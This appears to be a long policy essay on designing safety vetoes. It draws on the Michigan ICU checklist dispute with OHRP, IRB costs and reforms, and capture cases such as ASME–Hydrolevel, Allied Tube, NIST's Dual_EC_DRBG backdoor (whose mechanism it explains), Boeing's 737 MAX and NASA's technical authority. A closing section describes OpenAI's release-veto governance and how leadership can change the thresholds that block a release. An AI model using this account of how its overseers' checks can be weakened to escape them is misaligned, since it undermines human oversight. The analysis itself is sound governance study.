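Patients in intensive care often have a tube called a central venous catheter in a large vein. In the early 2000s, infections from these catheters may have killed up to 28,000 intensive-care patients a year in the United States. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reports a test of a way to prevent these infections. The test was federally funded and took place mostly in Michigan.

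They asked staff to follow five practices that the government already recommended: wash their hands, use full sterile barriers, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the groin if possible and remove catheters that patients no longer need. The hospitals taught these practices, stocked a cart with the supplies and used a checklist. If someone inserting a catheter skipped a step, colleagues were to stop the procedure unless it was an emergency, so the programme contained a small safety veto of its own.

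Of the 108 intensive care units that joined, 103 supplied data. Doctors measure these infections per 1,000 catheter-days, and a catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day. The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. The mean, which was pulled up by a few units with high rates, fell from 7.7 to 1.4 by the last part of the 18-month follow-up. The final reduction was an estimated 66%, based on a statistical model that adjusted for the type and size of hospital.

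The study had no randomised control group, and 48 of the 103 units supplied no figures from before the change. AHRQ PSNet (2012), a federal patient safety site, describes a later randomised trial that supports the result. Infection rates fell sharply in both groups once they adopted the programme.

The Johns Hopkins IRB had classified the project as exempt because, according to *Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research*, researchers recorded the information without identifying anyone. A reader of the published results then complained to the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that oversees IRBs.

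In a letter to Johns Hopkins, OHRP (2007) found that the project was not exempt. It also found that patients and hospital staff were research subjects, that the board should have reviewed the study properly, and that the researchers had not met the consent rules. In a letter to the Michigan hospital association, OHRP (2007) recorded that the association had advised hospitals to suspend all the project's activities immediately.

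Accounts differ on what stopped. The surgeon Atul Gawande wrote in the New York Times that Johns Hopkins had to halt the programme and its plans to extend it to New Jersey and Rhode Island. He called the decision "bizarre and dangerous". According to an editor's note in ECRI's *Michigan's Focus on ICU Patient Safety Achieves Success* (2008), hospitals paused some data collection and reporting but kept their safety practices. The second account is probably closer to what happened to patient care in Michigan, although hospitals elsewhere may have lost time.

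OHRP defended itself in January 2008. It said any hospital could use the checklist to improve care, and even track the results, without considering the research rules, but that the rules applied once an institution planned to study whether the checklist worked (quoted in Relias Media's *OHRP action shuts down quality improvement research in Michigan*). Peter Pronovost, who led the project, took this to mean that nearly any attempt to collect data would need review.

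He overstated the office's position, but the distinction is still awkward. Patients get the same soap, drapes and disinfectant whether or not anyone intends to publish. Under the Common Rule, whether an activity needs review depends mainly on whether it is research, and its danger is considered afterwards. A hospital can therefore avoid review by introducing a change without studying whether it works. Someone drafting a safety veto should make danger the trigger wherever possible, because a trigger based on purpose will catch harmless projects and miss dangerous ones.

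The dispute ended quickly after Gawande's article. The Hopkins board approved the project on 4 January. "We checked a different box, and it was quickly approved," Pronovost said in Relias Media's *Fallout from controversial OHRP decision regarding IC may confuse PIs, IRBs*. On 14 February, 100 days after the November letters, OHRP (2008) closed the Michigan case. It accepted that the checklist had become normal care and that the hospitals were no longer doing research on people. It added that the original study would probably have qualified for a faster form of review and a waiver of consent.

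OHRP's acting director said the regulations "should not have inhibited this activity". He had a point on the law, because faster review and a waiver of consent would probably have answered the office's main objections, though not its separate finding that Johns Hopkins had failed to ensure that every collaborating institution held an approved assurance, a written promise to follow the federal rules. The Hospitalist's *Boost QI Research* noted that the office had not significantly changed its position.

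The case is an odd example of mission creep, because the local board had read its powers narrowly and the federal office told it to read them more widely. Johns Hopkins agreed to look through its other quality-improvement proposals that sought federal money. If one lacked proper review, the university would tell its researchers that collecting new data needed board approval and that it would not accept an application for an exemption. It also wrote a policy under which checking whether an established programme meets its goals, purely to improve that programme, is not research. OHRP replied, "This statement is not always true." A careful administrator who receives such a reply will send almost everything to the board.

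The hospital association had similarly told its members not to resume until they had board approval, and OHRP had to explain that they no longer needed it. The office said that members who still sought approval would be going "above and beyond the regulatory requirements".

A better procedure would have separated the board's error from the question of whether patients were at risk. The board had used the wrong category, but nobody had suggested that hand washing was harming patients. OHRP could have let data collection continue for 60 days while a board reviewed it. The FDA similarly lets patients stay on a drug during a hold when their safety requires it.

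### What delay costs

Before the study, the participating Michigan units reported 695 infections a year, so a 66% reduction would prevent about 460. If 35% of those patients would have died, which is the upper end of the national estimate, the programme saved up to 160 lives a year. New Jersey and Rhode Island together had about as many people as Michigan. If their hospitals had similar infection rates and the dispute delayed the programme there by 100 days, a rough estimate is that up to 44 more patients could have died. The true number may be far lower, since hospitals were free to adopt the checklist without joining a study.

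Ordinary reviews take smaller amounts of time and money, but these add up. Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, tracked one observational study at 43 clinics for US veterans. The study's staff spent about 4,680 hours over 19 months on IRB work, or 109 hours per clinic. Sugarman and colleagues (2005), in *The Cost of Institutional Review Boards in Academic Medical Centers*, found that boards cost a median of about $740,000 a year to run, with a range from roughly $170,000 to $4.7 million. Both studies are old, and neither measured how much of the time and money was wasted.

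Universities can also lengthen the process by adding committees. *Scientific Review Committees as part of institutional review of human participant research* compared review times at seven sites before and after they introduced or changed a separate committee to judge the science. Median IRB review time rose from 24 to 30 days. About 40% of studies were approved within 22 days in both periods, so the slower ones accounted for the increase. The comparison had no control group, so other changes may explain the increase, but the result doesn't support the hope that a scientific committee would speed up the ethics board's review.

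HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer*, a 2026 plan to speed up drug trials, states that requirements including IRB approval and contract negotiation can delay a trial's first enrolment by up to 13 months. That figure is a maximum, and it covers the work of hospital lawyers as well as the boards. A median review time of 24 to 30 days suggests that IRBs are not the main cause of a typical wait, although a few studies may spend many months in review.

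### Whether prior review earns its keep

The historian Zachary Schrag argues in *Ethical Imperialism* (2010) that officials built the system around medical experiments and then extended it to social science without seriously investigating whether social scientists were hurting people. They consulted few of the disciplines affected. On this account, the scope was too wide from the start, and later boards had little idea what they were meant to prevent in an oral history or a study of local politics. Some boards then applied medical ideas that didn't fit, such as a doctor's duty never to set out to harm a patient. A historian may properly want to expose a former official's misconduct, even if that harms the official.

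Carl Schneider, a law professor at the University of Michigan, goes further in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) and would abolish prior review altogether. He argues that research is not especially dangerous, that boards make poor decisions with few rules and little accountability, and that delaying useful medical research kills people. Those victims are hard to see, like the patients a delayed drug would have saved.

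The earlier formula supports part of this argument, since a rarer danger must be more serious to justify a veto. An experimental drug can easily meet that standard because a bad trial may kill several people, but a questionnaire about shopping habits almost certainly can't. So the argument is strongest against reviewing everything, and much weaker against reviewing research that could injure someone.

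Defenders of IRBs can reply that Schneider's low injury rates come from a world in which the boards already exist. A researcher who expects a board to ask about an impurity or a suicidal patient will probably deal with the problem before applying. The harm this prevents won't appear in the board's files, just as IETF ballots don't show the changes that authors made to avoid a DISCUSS. Professional ethics also failed to restrain the doctors at Tuskegee and Willowbrook, who were mainstream figures. A board that refuses almost nothing could still do a great deal of good if it deters one such study in a generation.

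That is a serious argument, but nobody knows how large the effect is. Attitudes to consent, the law on patients' rights and the habits of journals all changed in the same decades, and no country assigned ethics boards to universities at random, so the boards' effect is hard to separate from the rest. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office recommended that federal agencies bring experts together to work out how to measure whether IRBs protect people, nearly half a century after Congress put the boards into law.

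Some defenders also think the rules are better than the way officials apply them. Relias Media's *Here's how the Johns Hopkins and OHRP controversy unfolded* summarises two editorials about Michigan in the New England Journal of Medicine. Franklin Miller and Ezekiel Emanuel thought OHRP was wrong to insist on consent, because the regulations allow a waiver when the risk is low and asking everyone is impractical. Mary Ann Baily thought extra bureaucracy around such projects exposed patients to more harm than benefit. Reformers who agree with Miller and Emanuel would retrain the boards, while those who agree with Baily would exempt more projects from board review.

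The evidence seems good enough to justify prior review of research that carries a real risk of injury, but too weak to justify it for most surveys and interviews with adults. A National Academies committee took a similar position in *Proposed Revisions to the Common Rule for the Protection of Human Subjects in the Behavioral and Social Sciences* (2014). It supported letting researchers register many low-risk studies and begin without a board's approval, and asked for more research on how well the system works.

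### The revised Common Rule

The government published a revised Common Rule in January 2017, and institutions had to follow most of it from January 2019. *Getting Interdisciplinary Teams into the Field* lists the main changes: less repeat review of approved studies, new categories outside IRB review, wider exemptions, more detailed consent and a single board for many multi-institution studies.

Oral history, journalism and biography no longer count as research under the rule, which settled one of Schrag's main complaints. Low-risk studies no longer need a yearly review by default, and a board that wants one must record its reasons. That requirement is worth copying because it means a board has to do some work to widen its scope.

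Under another change, surveys that collect sensitive information about identifiable people can be exempt if a board carries out a "limited review" of privacy and confidentiality. The board must still approve the exemption, but it considers only the risk that these surveys pose. A safety committee could likewise check a product that stores medical records only for possible leaks, and leave the rest of the design to the engineers.

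Officials had first proposed going further, by placing several kinds of activity outside the rule altogether. *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review* explains that they dropped these "exclusions" after commenters called them confusing and asked who would decide whether one applied. One of the dropped exclusions would have covered some quality-improvement work on accepted medical practices, so a project like Michigan's could still face the same argument. The final rule also left open who decides whether a study is exempt, and most universities had long ago given that decision to their IRB offices.

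The Common Rule sets only a minimum for review. A university may still review an exempt survey, and fear of a shutdown gives it a reason to. Wider exemptions allow a cautious institution to review less but do not require it to. A designer who wants the scope to stay narrow also needs an upper limit, so that the veto holder has no power to delay work outside the veto's grounds.

The rule can also be too narrow. Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that it still doesn't cover research on genome sequences without names or other identifiers, although AI and large collections of health data have raised new doubts about the protections. A company could analyse a million such genomes without IRB review, while a student may have to ask an IRB for an exemption to interview ten shopkeepers.

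The single-board requirement, which took effect in January 2020, addresses the separate problem of having many boards review the same study. Suppose 67 hospitals want to join a study, each has its own board, and each board independently has a 10% chance of objecting to something harmless. The chance that at least one objects is 99.9%. An objecting board can only keep its own hospital out, but the researchers may have to change the plan everywhere to keep the study consistent. With one board, the chance of such an objection is 10%. There are also 66 fewer chances to catch a real danger, though these were never fully independent, since every board reads much the same protocol.

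Wagner and colleagues (2010) studied an early version of this idea in *Costs and Benefits of the National Cancer Institute Central Institutional Review Board*. Sites that used the institute's central board finished their initial reviews about 34 days sooner than other sites and spent about six fewer hours of staff time on each. With the number of sites then taking part, the central board cost about $55,000 a month more than it saved. Sites were not randomly assigned to use the central board, and the study did not compare the quality of the reviews.

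### Plans made in 2025 and 2026

The Common Rule's single-board requirement covers federally supported research, so it leaves out many trials that drug companies pay for. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, reports that the HHS plan includes a possible rule to require one "IRB of record". BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) says this would apply to industry trials at several sites and that the formal rulemaking could take more than a year. Relying on a single board makes the choice of board more important, especially when a company can hire a commercial one.

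HHS is also planning to loosen the Common Rule again, following a January 2025 executive order on deregulation. Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, quotes a government notice saying that changes should "redirect protective measures toward high-risk activities". The Illinois White Paper had recommended much the same thing. But the notice also proposes to redefine "undue influence", the kind of improper pressure a doctor might put on a patient to join a trial. Gill, a critic of the administration, fears that this will weaken protection for vulnerable people. HHS had not published the proposed text by late September, so it was too early to tell whether the change would remove needless reviews or part of the protection that Tuskegee showed was necessary.

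Nobody has shown that the 2017 revision reduced the burden nationwide. The pandemic study found that boards relied heavily on exemptions and faster reviews, but both existed before the revision, and the study did not compare their use with an earlier period. HHS evidently believes the burden is still too high, though a department under orders to deregulate would probably say so anyway. To find out whether the revision helped, universities would have needed to record, both before and after January 2019, how many exempt studies their boards handled, how long each took and how many hours the researchers spent. The government could have made that a condition of the new rule.

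## Keeping the veto holder independent

A captured veto holder can still meet every deadline and cite a permitted ground for every veto. Capture can shut out rivals (entry-barrier capture) or let unsafe products through (corrosive capture), and some protections help against only one of these.

### Safety codes used against competitors

A boiler that runs low on water can explode, so many boilers have a device that cuts off the fuel. In 1971 McDonnell & Miller (M&M) was the leading US maker of these devices. A newcomer, Hydrolevel, had just won a major customer from M&M with a cutoff that waited briefly before acting, so that bubbles and surges would not trigger it by mistake.

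The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler code that many governments write into law. John James, a vice president of M&M, was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (Hoke, 2011) recounts that James and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, an executive at a boiler insurer. James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and another M&M executive signed it. ASME, unaware that Hardin had helped write the question, gave it to him to answer.

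ASME let a subcommittee chairman reply alone if the reply was marked unofficial. Hardin replied that a time delay gave "no positive assurance" against dangerously low water. The letter went out on ASME's stationery, and M&M's salesmen used it to turn customers against Hydrolevel. Hydrolevel found out months later and obtained a correction saying that a delay was acceptable if the fuel still stopped in time. Many customers stayed away, and the company filed for bankruptcy before its lawsuit came to trial.

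In 1980 a group of steel companies used a vote to influence the National Electrical Code, which the National Fire Protection Association publishes and many state and local governments adopt. The code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, and a manufacturer of plastic conduit proposed adding its own product. An expert panel approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority at the association's annual meeting.

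The country's largest producer of steel conduit and its allies packed the meeting with new members they had recruited, 230 of them according to Quimbee's case summary, *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

The plastic manufacturer sued, and in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the steel producer by seven votes to two. US law generally shields people from antitrust claims over lobbying the government, even if they want a rule that hurts a competitor. The Court would not extend that immunity to a company that votes on a private product standard in which it has an economic interest. The steel group had technically followed the association's rules, but the Court held that an association cannot excuse such conduct by adopting rules that lack adequate safeguards.

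Steel makers could have honestly worried about how plastic behaves in a fire, but the vote didn't show whether they did, because the recruits were there only to vote no. Both cases come closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard than most alleged capture does, because the courts had evidence of the companies' intent and methods.

### A random-number generator that should have failed

Encryption depends on numbers that an attacker cannot predict. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, approves methods for generating them. In 2006 it approved one called Dual_EC_DRBG, which came from the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA both protects US government communications and spies on foreign ones.

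The method uses two public points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, and a secret number *s* that changes at every step. The output is most of the x-coordinate of *sQ*, and the next secret number is the x-coordinate of *sP*. Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person can recover *sQ* from the output and multiply it by *d*:

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

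The result reveals the next secret number, and with it all the later output. Working out *d* from *P* and *Q* is impractical, but whoever chooses the points can pick *d* first. The output leaves out only 16 bits of the coordinate, so an attacker has at most about 65,000 possibilities to try.

Cryptographers warned of this possible backdoor while the standard was still a draft. They also noticed a slight statistical bias in the output. According to the minutes in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, 2014), fixing the bias would have made the backdoor impractical to use. NIST instead added a way to generate different points, which nobody seems to have used. It recommended the original points and required every product that sought its validation to include them.

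*Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015) gives an insider's explanation. NIST lacked expertise in elliptic curves and relied on the NSA for it, and the editing committee ignored or played down outside comments. The Defense Department was already using the algorithm, and NIST thought a backdoor unlikely, so in effect it left critics to prove there was one. NIST's staff later concluded that they should have asked whether to approve an algorithm that could have a backdoor, rather than whether they thought it had one.

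In September 2013, news reports based on Edward Snowden's leaks suggested that the NSA had planted a backdoor in a cryptographic algorithm included in NIST's standards. NIST told people to stop using the algorithm and removed it from its standards in April 2014. About 70 government vendors were still using it in September 2013, according to Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014), although public doubts about it dated back to 2007.

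### Ethics boards paid by the companies they review

Some IRBs are businesses. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, calls a board "independent" if it does not belong to an institution that conducts or sponsors research. Such a board may still depend on sponsors for its income.

GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) reports that independent boards reviewed 25% of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the independent boards' share in 2021, or roughly 44% of the total.

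Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that a focus on profit or speed might distract these boards from possible harm to subjects. Three thought that a for-profit board might be more inclined to approve a study, and to do it quickly, to please a client. In GAO's small sample, two independent boards took about 3 weeks to give final approval, while two boards attached to institutions took about 18 weeks. The faster approvals could reflect weaker review, but they could also reflect that independent boards meet more often, pay their members and employ more staff.

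In a 2009 undercover test, the GAO got one commercial board to approve a study of a fictitious device. But nobody has shown that commercial boards as a group approve more dangerous studies than university boards, which are also under pressure to approve research.

### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers. The FAA lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve parts of the design on the agency's behalf, under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization.

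The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down automatically, and a faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

Business Jet Traveler reports that one of the employees acting for the FAA raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 about repeated MCAS activation but did not pass them on to the agency. The Transportation Department's inspector general, quoted by World of Aviation, found cases in which an engineer worked on a design and then approved it for the FAA.

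In the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, the committee's Democratic staff blamed the FAA's weak oversight on "regulatory capture". JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists Boeing's influence over that oversight among the committee's five main factors, along with production pressure and concealment. Capture is a reasonable explanation, but a simpler one also fits some of the failures, which is that the FAA did not know enough to object. In those cases, making the FAA tougher on Boeing would not have helped, because it did not know about the danger.

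### Appointment and removal

The steel companies' plan depended on adding new voters after learning what the vote was about. A body can easily prevent this by limiting the vote on a proposal to people who were members before it arrived. It can also cap the number of votes from any one industry.

The danger for a small committee is that whoever appoints its members can control its decisions. Suppose that any two of a committee's five members can block a project. An appointer who wants to stop a rival's project needs only two compliant members, but one who wants to guarantee approval for their own project needs four. If one seat comes up each year, blocking the rival's project takes two years and guaranteeing approval takes four. Requiring three votes to block would make both take three years.

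Different groups should choose the members of the body that holds the veto. In a company, for example, the board might choose two members, an outside professional body two, and the staff one. Splitting the appointments doesn't keep the body independent if the members come from the same circle, which is why critics have raised questions about the overlapping boards at OpenAI. Boeing chose the employees who acted for the FAA until a 2020 law gave the agency a say in each appointment.

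The rules for removal matter at least as much as those for appointment, because a member who starts out independent can later become afraid of losing the post. A long, fixed term that cannot be renewed means members don't have to please anyone to be reappointed. A charter should also list the grounds for removal, such as misconduct or prolonged absence, and exclude disagreement with a decision. However, these protections may leave an organisation with a poor appointee for years. A shorter first term would limit that damage, but members would again be tempted to please whoever decides on their reappointment.

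### Pay and budget

NASA's shuttle programme paid for the safety staff who were supposed to check it, and research sponsors pay the commercial institutional review boards (IRBs) that review their studies. If the fee is due before the review and does not depend on the result, the board has no direct financial reward for approving a study. It can still hope to win repeat business by approving it, unless someone other than the sponsor picks the board.

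Letting a sponsor choose its review board can do more damage than letting it pay the board. Suppose that each board misses 20% of unsafe studies, and that a sponsor whose study is refused can quietly take it to another board. With three independent boards, the chance that at least one approves an unsafe study is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The sponsor has turned one veto into what Sah and Stiglitz call a polyarchy, in which any unit can approve. A second board can still help catch wrongful refusals, as long as it sees the first board's reasons.

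Consolidation may make it easier for a large board to say no, because a sponsor unhappy with it has few others to go to. But if two companies review 44% of drug research, a bad habit at either affects many studies.

Managers can punish a veto holder by cutting its annual budget, which is less conspicuous than dismissal. A safety office that loses three of its ten reviewers after an unpopular block keeps all its formal powers but has fewer people to exercise them. A multi-year budget, set by someone outside the project and tied to the number of proposals, makes such cuts harder. The offices that oversee veto holders can also run short of staff. In December 2025, OHRP, the federal office that oversees IRBs, told GAO that staff reductions were slowing its work on inspections.

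### Conflict rules

Two rules would have hindered James and Hardin: nobody may answer a question they helped to write, and nobody may single-handedly issue an opinion on a competitor's product. ASME and other standards bodies have since changed their procedures, and Hoke writes that they now emphasise consensus on interpretations as well as on standards.

Hoke considers it ethical for engineers with a stake in the outcome to participate if the committee balances the various interests and everyone discloses theirs. This approach works less well for a veto on one company's product than for a standard that many people will have to live with, because the winners and losers of a veto are usually obvious before anyone votes.

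Conflict-of-interest rules are often weak when they rely on people to report their own conflicts. Federal rules bar IRB members from reviewing studies in which they have a conflicting interest, except to answer the board's questions. But GAO cites a 2015 survey of IRB members at academic institutions. Of those who told the survey they had conflicts, 20% did not always disclose them to the board, down from 45% in 2005. In the 2015 survey, 32% did not always leave the room and 25% voted anyway. A public register lists US drug and device companies' payments to doctors, but only one of the 11 boards in GAO's sample reported checking it.

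The organisation that runs the board can also have a conflict of interest, and federal rules do not require IRBs to manage it. Some commercial boards do so voluntarily. They bar members from owning shares in the company, keep its sales staff out of meetings, and hide the studies under review from its investors, who may also own stakes in the sponsors. These precautions are sensible, but experts told GAO there was no evidence yet that they lead to more ethical decisions.

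### Access to information and the staff to understand it

The Boeing employee who spotted a problem in 2016 did not have the FAA's authority to act on it. A delegation scheme should require anyone who acts for a regulator to report every safety concern directly to the regulator at the same time as they tell their employer. Otherwise, a manager can keep a danger from the regulator by persuading one subordinate that it is under control.

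The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General audited the FAA's certification of Boeing's MAX in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. The auditors were not sure that the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk problems among the Boeing staff to whom it delegated work. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations.

A veto holder can make little use of information it cannot interpret. NIST had been told about the possible backdoor, but it had too few people who could judge the warning without asking the NSA. The law requires NIST to consult the NSA. NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, a panel of outside advisers, insisted that NIST be able to assess and reject the NSA's advice, though it did not object to the consultation itself. The panel told NIST to employ more cryptographers and involve outside experts more.

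NIST's staff also planned to name every co-author of a standard, identify the NSA's contributions, require public analysis of any algorithm the NSA designed, and answer every comment in public. They wanted better records because they had found it hard to reconstruct what had happened. When the outside experts asked for NIST's correspondence with the NSA, NIST couldn't release it until the NSA had reviewed it. A veto holder should be free to show its own files to whoever investigates it.

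Kelsey thought these changes might help but were "mostly" not enough to prevent a repeat. He put more weight on NIST's own expertise, a change in its culture and an awareness that well-funded attackers target standards. That seems right, because even if a rule about naming co-authors had let outsiders know whom to suspect, someone at NIST would still have had to be willing to turn down a powerful partner.

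### Protection from retaliation

An engineer who blocks a project may have to ask the managers who run it for a promotion next year. The FAA alleged that Boeing had unduly pressured or interfered with employees who acted for the agency. Boeing settled two such cases for $1.21 million, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. That was about 1% of the list price of one 737 MAX, so it was unlikely to deter anyone by itself. The 2020 law allows larger penalties.

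Pressure on a veto holder can continue even under public scrutiny. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA used a simulator to test how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Senate Commerce Committee investigators, acting on information from whistleblowers, found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests.

Retaliation is hard to prove because it often looks like an ordinary business decision. A charter can shift the burden of proof to the company. For example, it could require the company to show an outside reviewer that any demotion, transfer or bad appraisal within two years of someone signing a block had another cause. This would also protect some employees who perform badly, and someone might block a project just to gain protection. Limiting the rule to blocks made on permitted grounds, with written reasons, reduces that risk.

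People should also be able to reach the veto holder without going through their manager. Even a committee member with a secure seat may not hear about a fault if the engineers who know about it are afraid to call.

### Liability of the host body

ASME claimed that it should not have to pay for what James and Hardin did. Its lawyer argued at the U.S. Supreme Court that the two men were not working for the society when they met to plan the letter. The jury had found for Hydrolevel even though the trial judge told jurors that ASME was liable only if it had endorsed the men's actions or the men had acted in its interests.

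In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the verdict by six votes to three. The majority held that an organisation is liable for antitrust violations by people who appear to speak for it, even if they act only for themselves or their employers. *Nonprofit Associations Are Subject to Antitrust Liability* describes this as the first case in which the Court applied this principle of agency law to antitrust. The majority's reasoning, which is useful to anyone designing a veto, was that ASME had lent its reputation to its subcommittee officers and was best placed to stop them from abusing it. If ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have a reason to supervise them as little as possible and stay ignorant of what they did. Hoke puts the judgment against ASME at $4.5 million.

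OHRP moved in the other direction on research ethics. From 2009 it said that a university using an outside IRB would not be liable if that board broke the rules, because the board would be held responsible. People GAO interviewed thought this had encouraged universities to send more reviews to outside boards. The change may well have sped up multi-hospital studies, but it also gave universities less reason to check the boards they hired.

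Liability can also bias a veto holder. A manufacturer whose product is blocked knows it has lost money and can afford a lawyer, while people hurt by a product that should have been blocked may never find out who approved it. If only manufacturers sue, the veto holder will learn to approve too much. A host body should therefore be liable for bad faith and undisclosed conflicts of interest, whether the product was blocked or approved, but not for honest mistakes.

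### NASA's technical authority

In 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA combine several of these measures by creating an independent technical authority for the shuttle. The authority would set technical standards and be the only body able to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

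NASA's first version, introduced in late 2004, gave this authority to the agency's chief engineer, who delegated it to senior specialists in particular systems and disciplines. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in 2005, soon replaced it with one run mainly through the engineering departments of NASA's field centres. The new system kept its funding separate from the programmes and added parallel authorities for safety and for health. Reviewers were now closer to the hardware, but they also worked more closely with colleagues who had deadlines.

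NASA's rules require the technical authority's formal agreement before a programme accepts a remaining safety risk. But if the technical authority and the project manager disagree about another technical decision, the manager can go ahead at risk while the dispute moves up the hierarchy. The administrator, at the top of that hierarchy, is also responsible for getting the programmes finished.

The arrangement faced a public test in June 2006, before the shuttle Discovery's second flight since the accident. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both declared themselves "no go" because foam on part of the fuel tank might break off and damage the shuttle. Griffin overruled them. He argued that the danger was mainly to the vehicle, since the crew could wait at the space station for rescue, and that a delay would create schedule pressure later. Discovery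 flew safely in July.

This was a great improvement on the Challenger and Columbia launches in that the objection reached the person in charge, with reasons, before the launch, and he took responsibility for overriding it. But the two officials had a strong right to be heard rather than a veto. Under the three-key plan that a task force had proposed in 2002, the safety body could have kept Discovery on the ground. The safe flight does not settle who was right, because even a launch with a 5% chance of disaster usually ends well.

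NASA's shuttle record after the Columbia accident is encouraging, but it can't show how much the technical authority contributed. The shuttle flew 22 more times without a loss. At the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, it would have had about a 68% chance of doing so anyway. NASA had also redesigned parts of the fuel tank and started inspecting the heat shield in orbit.

### Whether independence costs too much expertise

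The people who understand a new technology best often work for the companies that build it. Boeing's engineers knew the MAX far better than most FAA staff did, and the NSA knew more about elliptic curves than NIST did. A committee of outsiders may know too little to judge well, like the harbour officer with no ties to shipping.

The cost is real, but expertise only helps if the expert speaks up. Suppose that a company insider recognises 95% of unsafe proposals and wrongly suspects 5% of safe ones, but keeps quiet half the time for fear of the boss. An outsider recognises only 70% of the unsafe ones and wrongly suspects 15% of the safe ones, but always objects. Among the earlier example's 40 proposals a year, of which 4 are unsafe, the results would be:

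| Reviewer | False passes a year | False blocks a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insider who speaks up half the time | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Outsider who always speaks up | 1.2 | 5.4 |

The outsider prevents 0.9 more false passes than the insider but causes 4.5 more false blocks, so the outsider is the better choice if a false pass is more than five times as harmful as a false block. An insider who always spoke up would make fewer errors of both kinds than the outsider, which is a good reason to spend money on protecting insiders from retaliation.

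An organisation can let insiders give evidence, answer questions and criticise a draft decision, while keeping the vote for people whose pay doesn't depend on the result. This works only if the voters know enough to ask good questions, so at least one of them should have built something similar. Retired engineers, academics and people from neighbouring industries can often fill that seat. Someone recently hired from the company under review should probably wait a year or two before voting on its products.

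Competitors can also do some of the checking. NIST's outside advisers encouraged it to develop standards through open competitions, in which rival teams submit designs and have a strong incentive to find flaws in each other's. This method needs several competent rivals and a judge who can tell a real flaw from an unfounded complaint. When only one company understands a technology, a veto holder may have to pay its own specialists to take the product apart and give them time to do it.

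## Setting up a veto inside an AI company

AI companies have given the power to stop a model mainly to their own executives and directors, whose independence is harder to protect.

OpenAI has the best-documented arrangement, partly because two state governments insisted on it. In October 2025 it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission, controlled by its original nonprofit. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the nonprofit's board, so it is formally outside the company whose releases it can stop. But all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the reorganisation.

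### Who recommends, who decides and who can stop a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's procedure for risks of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, speed up AI research, or help people make biological or chemical weapons, and it sets two thresholds for each ability. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger much worse, for example by helping someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger, for example by breaking into many well-defended systems without human help.

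Before OpenAI releases a model, staff test it and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper tests. If the model has crossed one, the group reads a second report on the safeguards. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release. It should keep its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as it can.

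The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, then decides, and may accept whatever risk remains. Leadership can also decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the framework. Leadership appoints the group's members for renewable one-year terms and picks the chair, who settles any disagreement. The group is therefore an adviser, and members who want to be reappointed have to stay on good terms with the leaders they advise.

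OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review leadership's decisions and demand reports. In 2024, OpenAI made it an independent board committee and gave it, along with the full board, the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Its first members were Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; the chief executive of Quora; a retired US Army general; and a former Sony general counsel. They bring outside judgement, but with only one machine learning researcher, the committee depends heavily on what OpenAI's staff tell it.

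OpenAI also planned in 2024 to have the SSC approve an integrated safety framework. Under the 2025 framework, changes instead go through the ordinary procedure, in which the Safety Advisory Group recommends and leadership decides. Unless the SSC or the board steps in, the people who want to release a model can therefore change the threshold blocking it.

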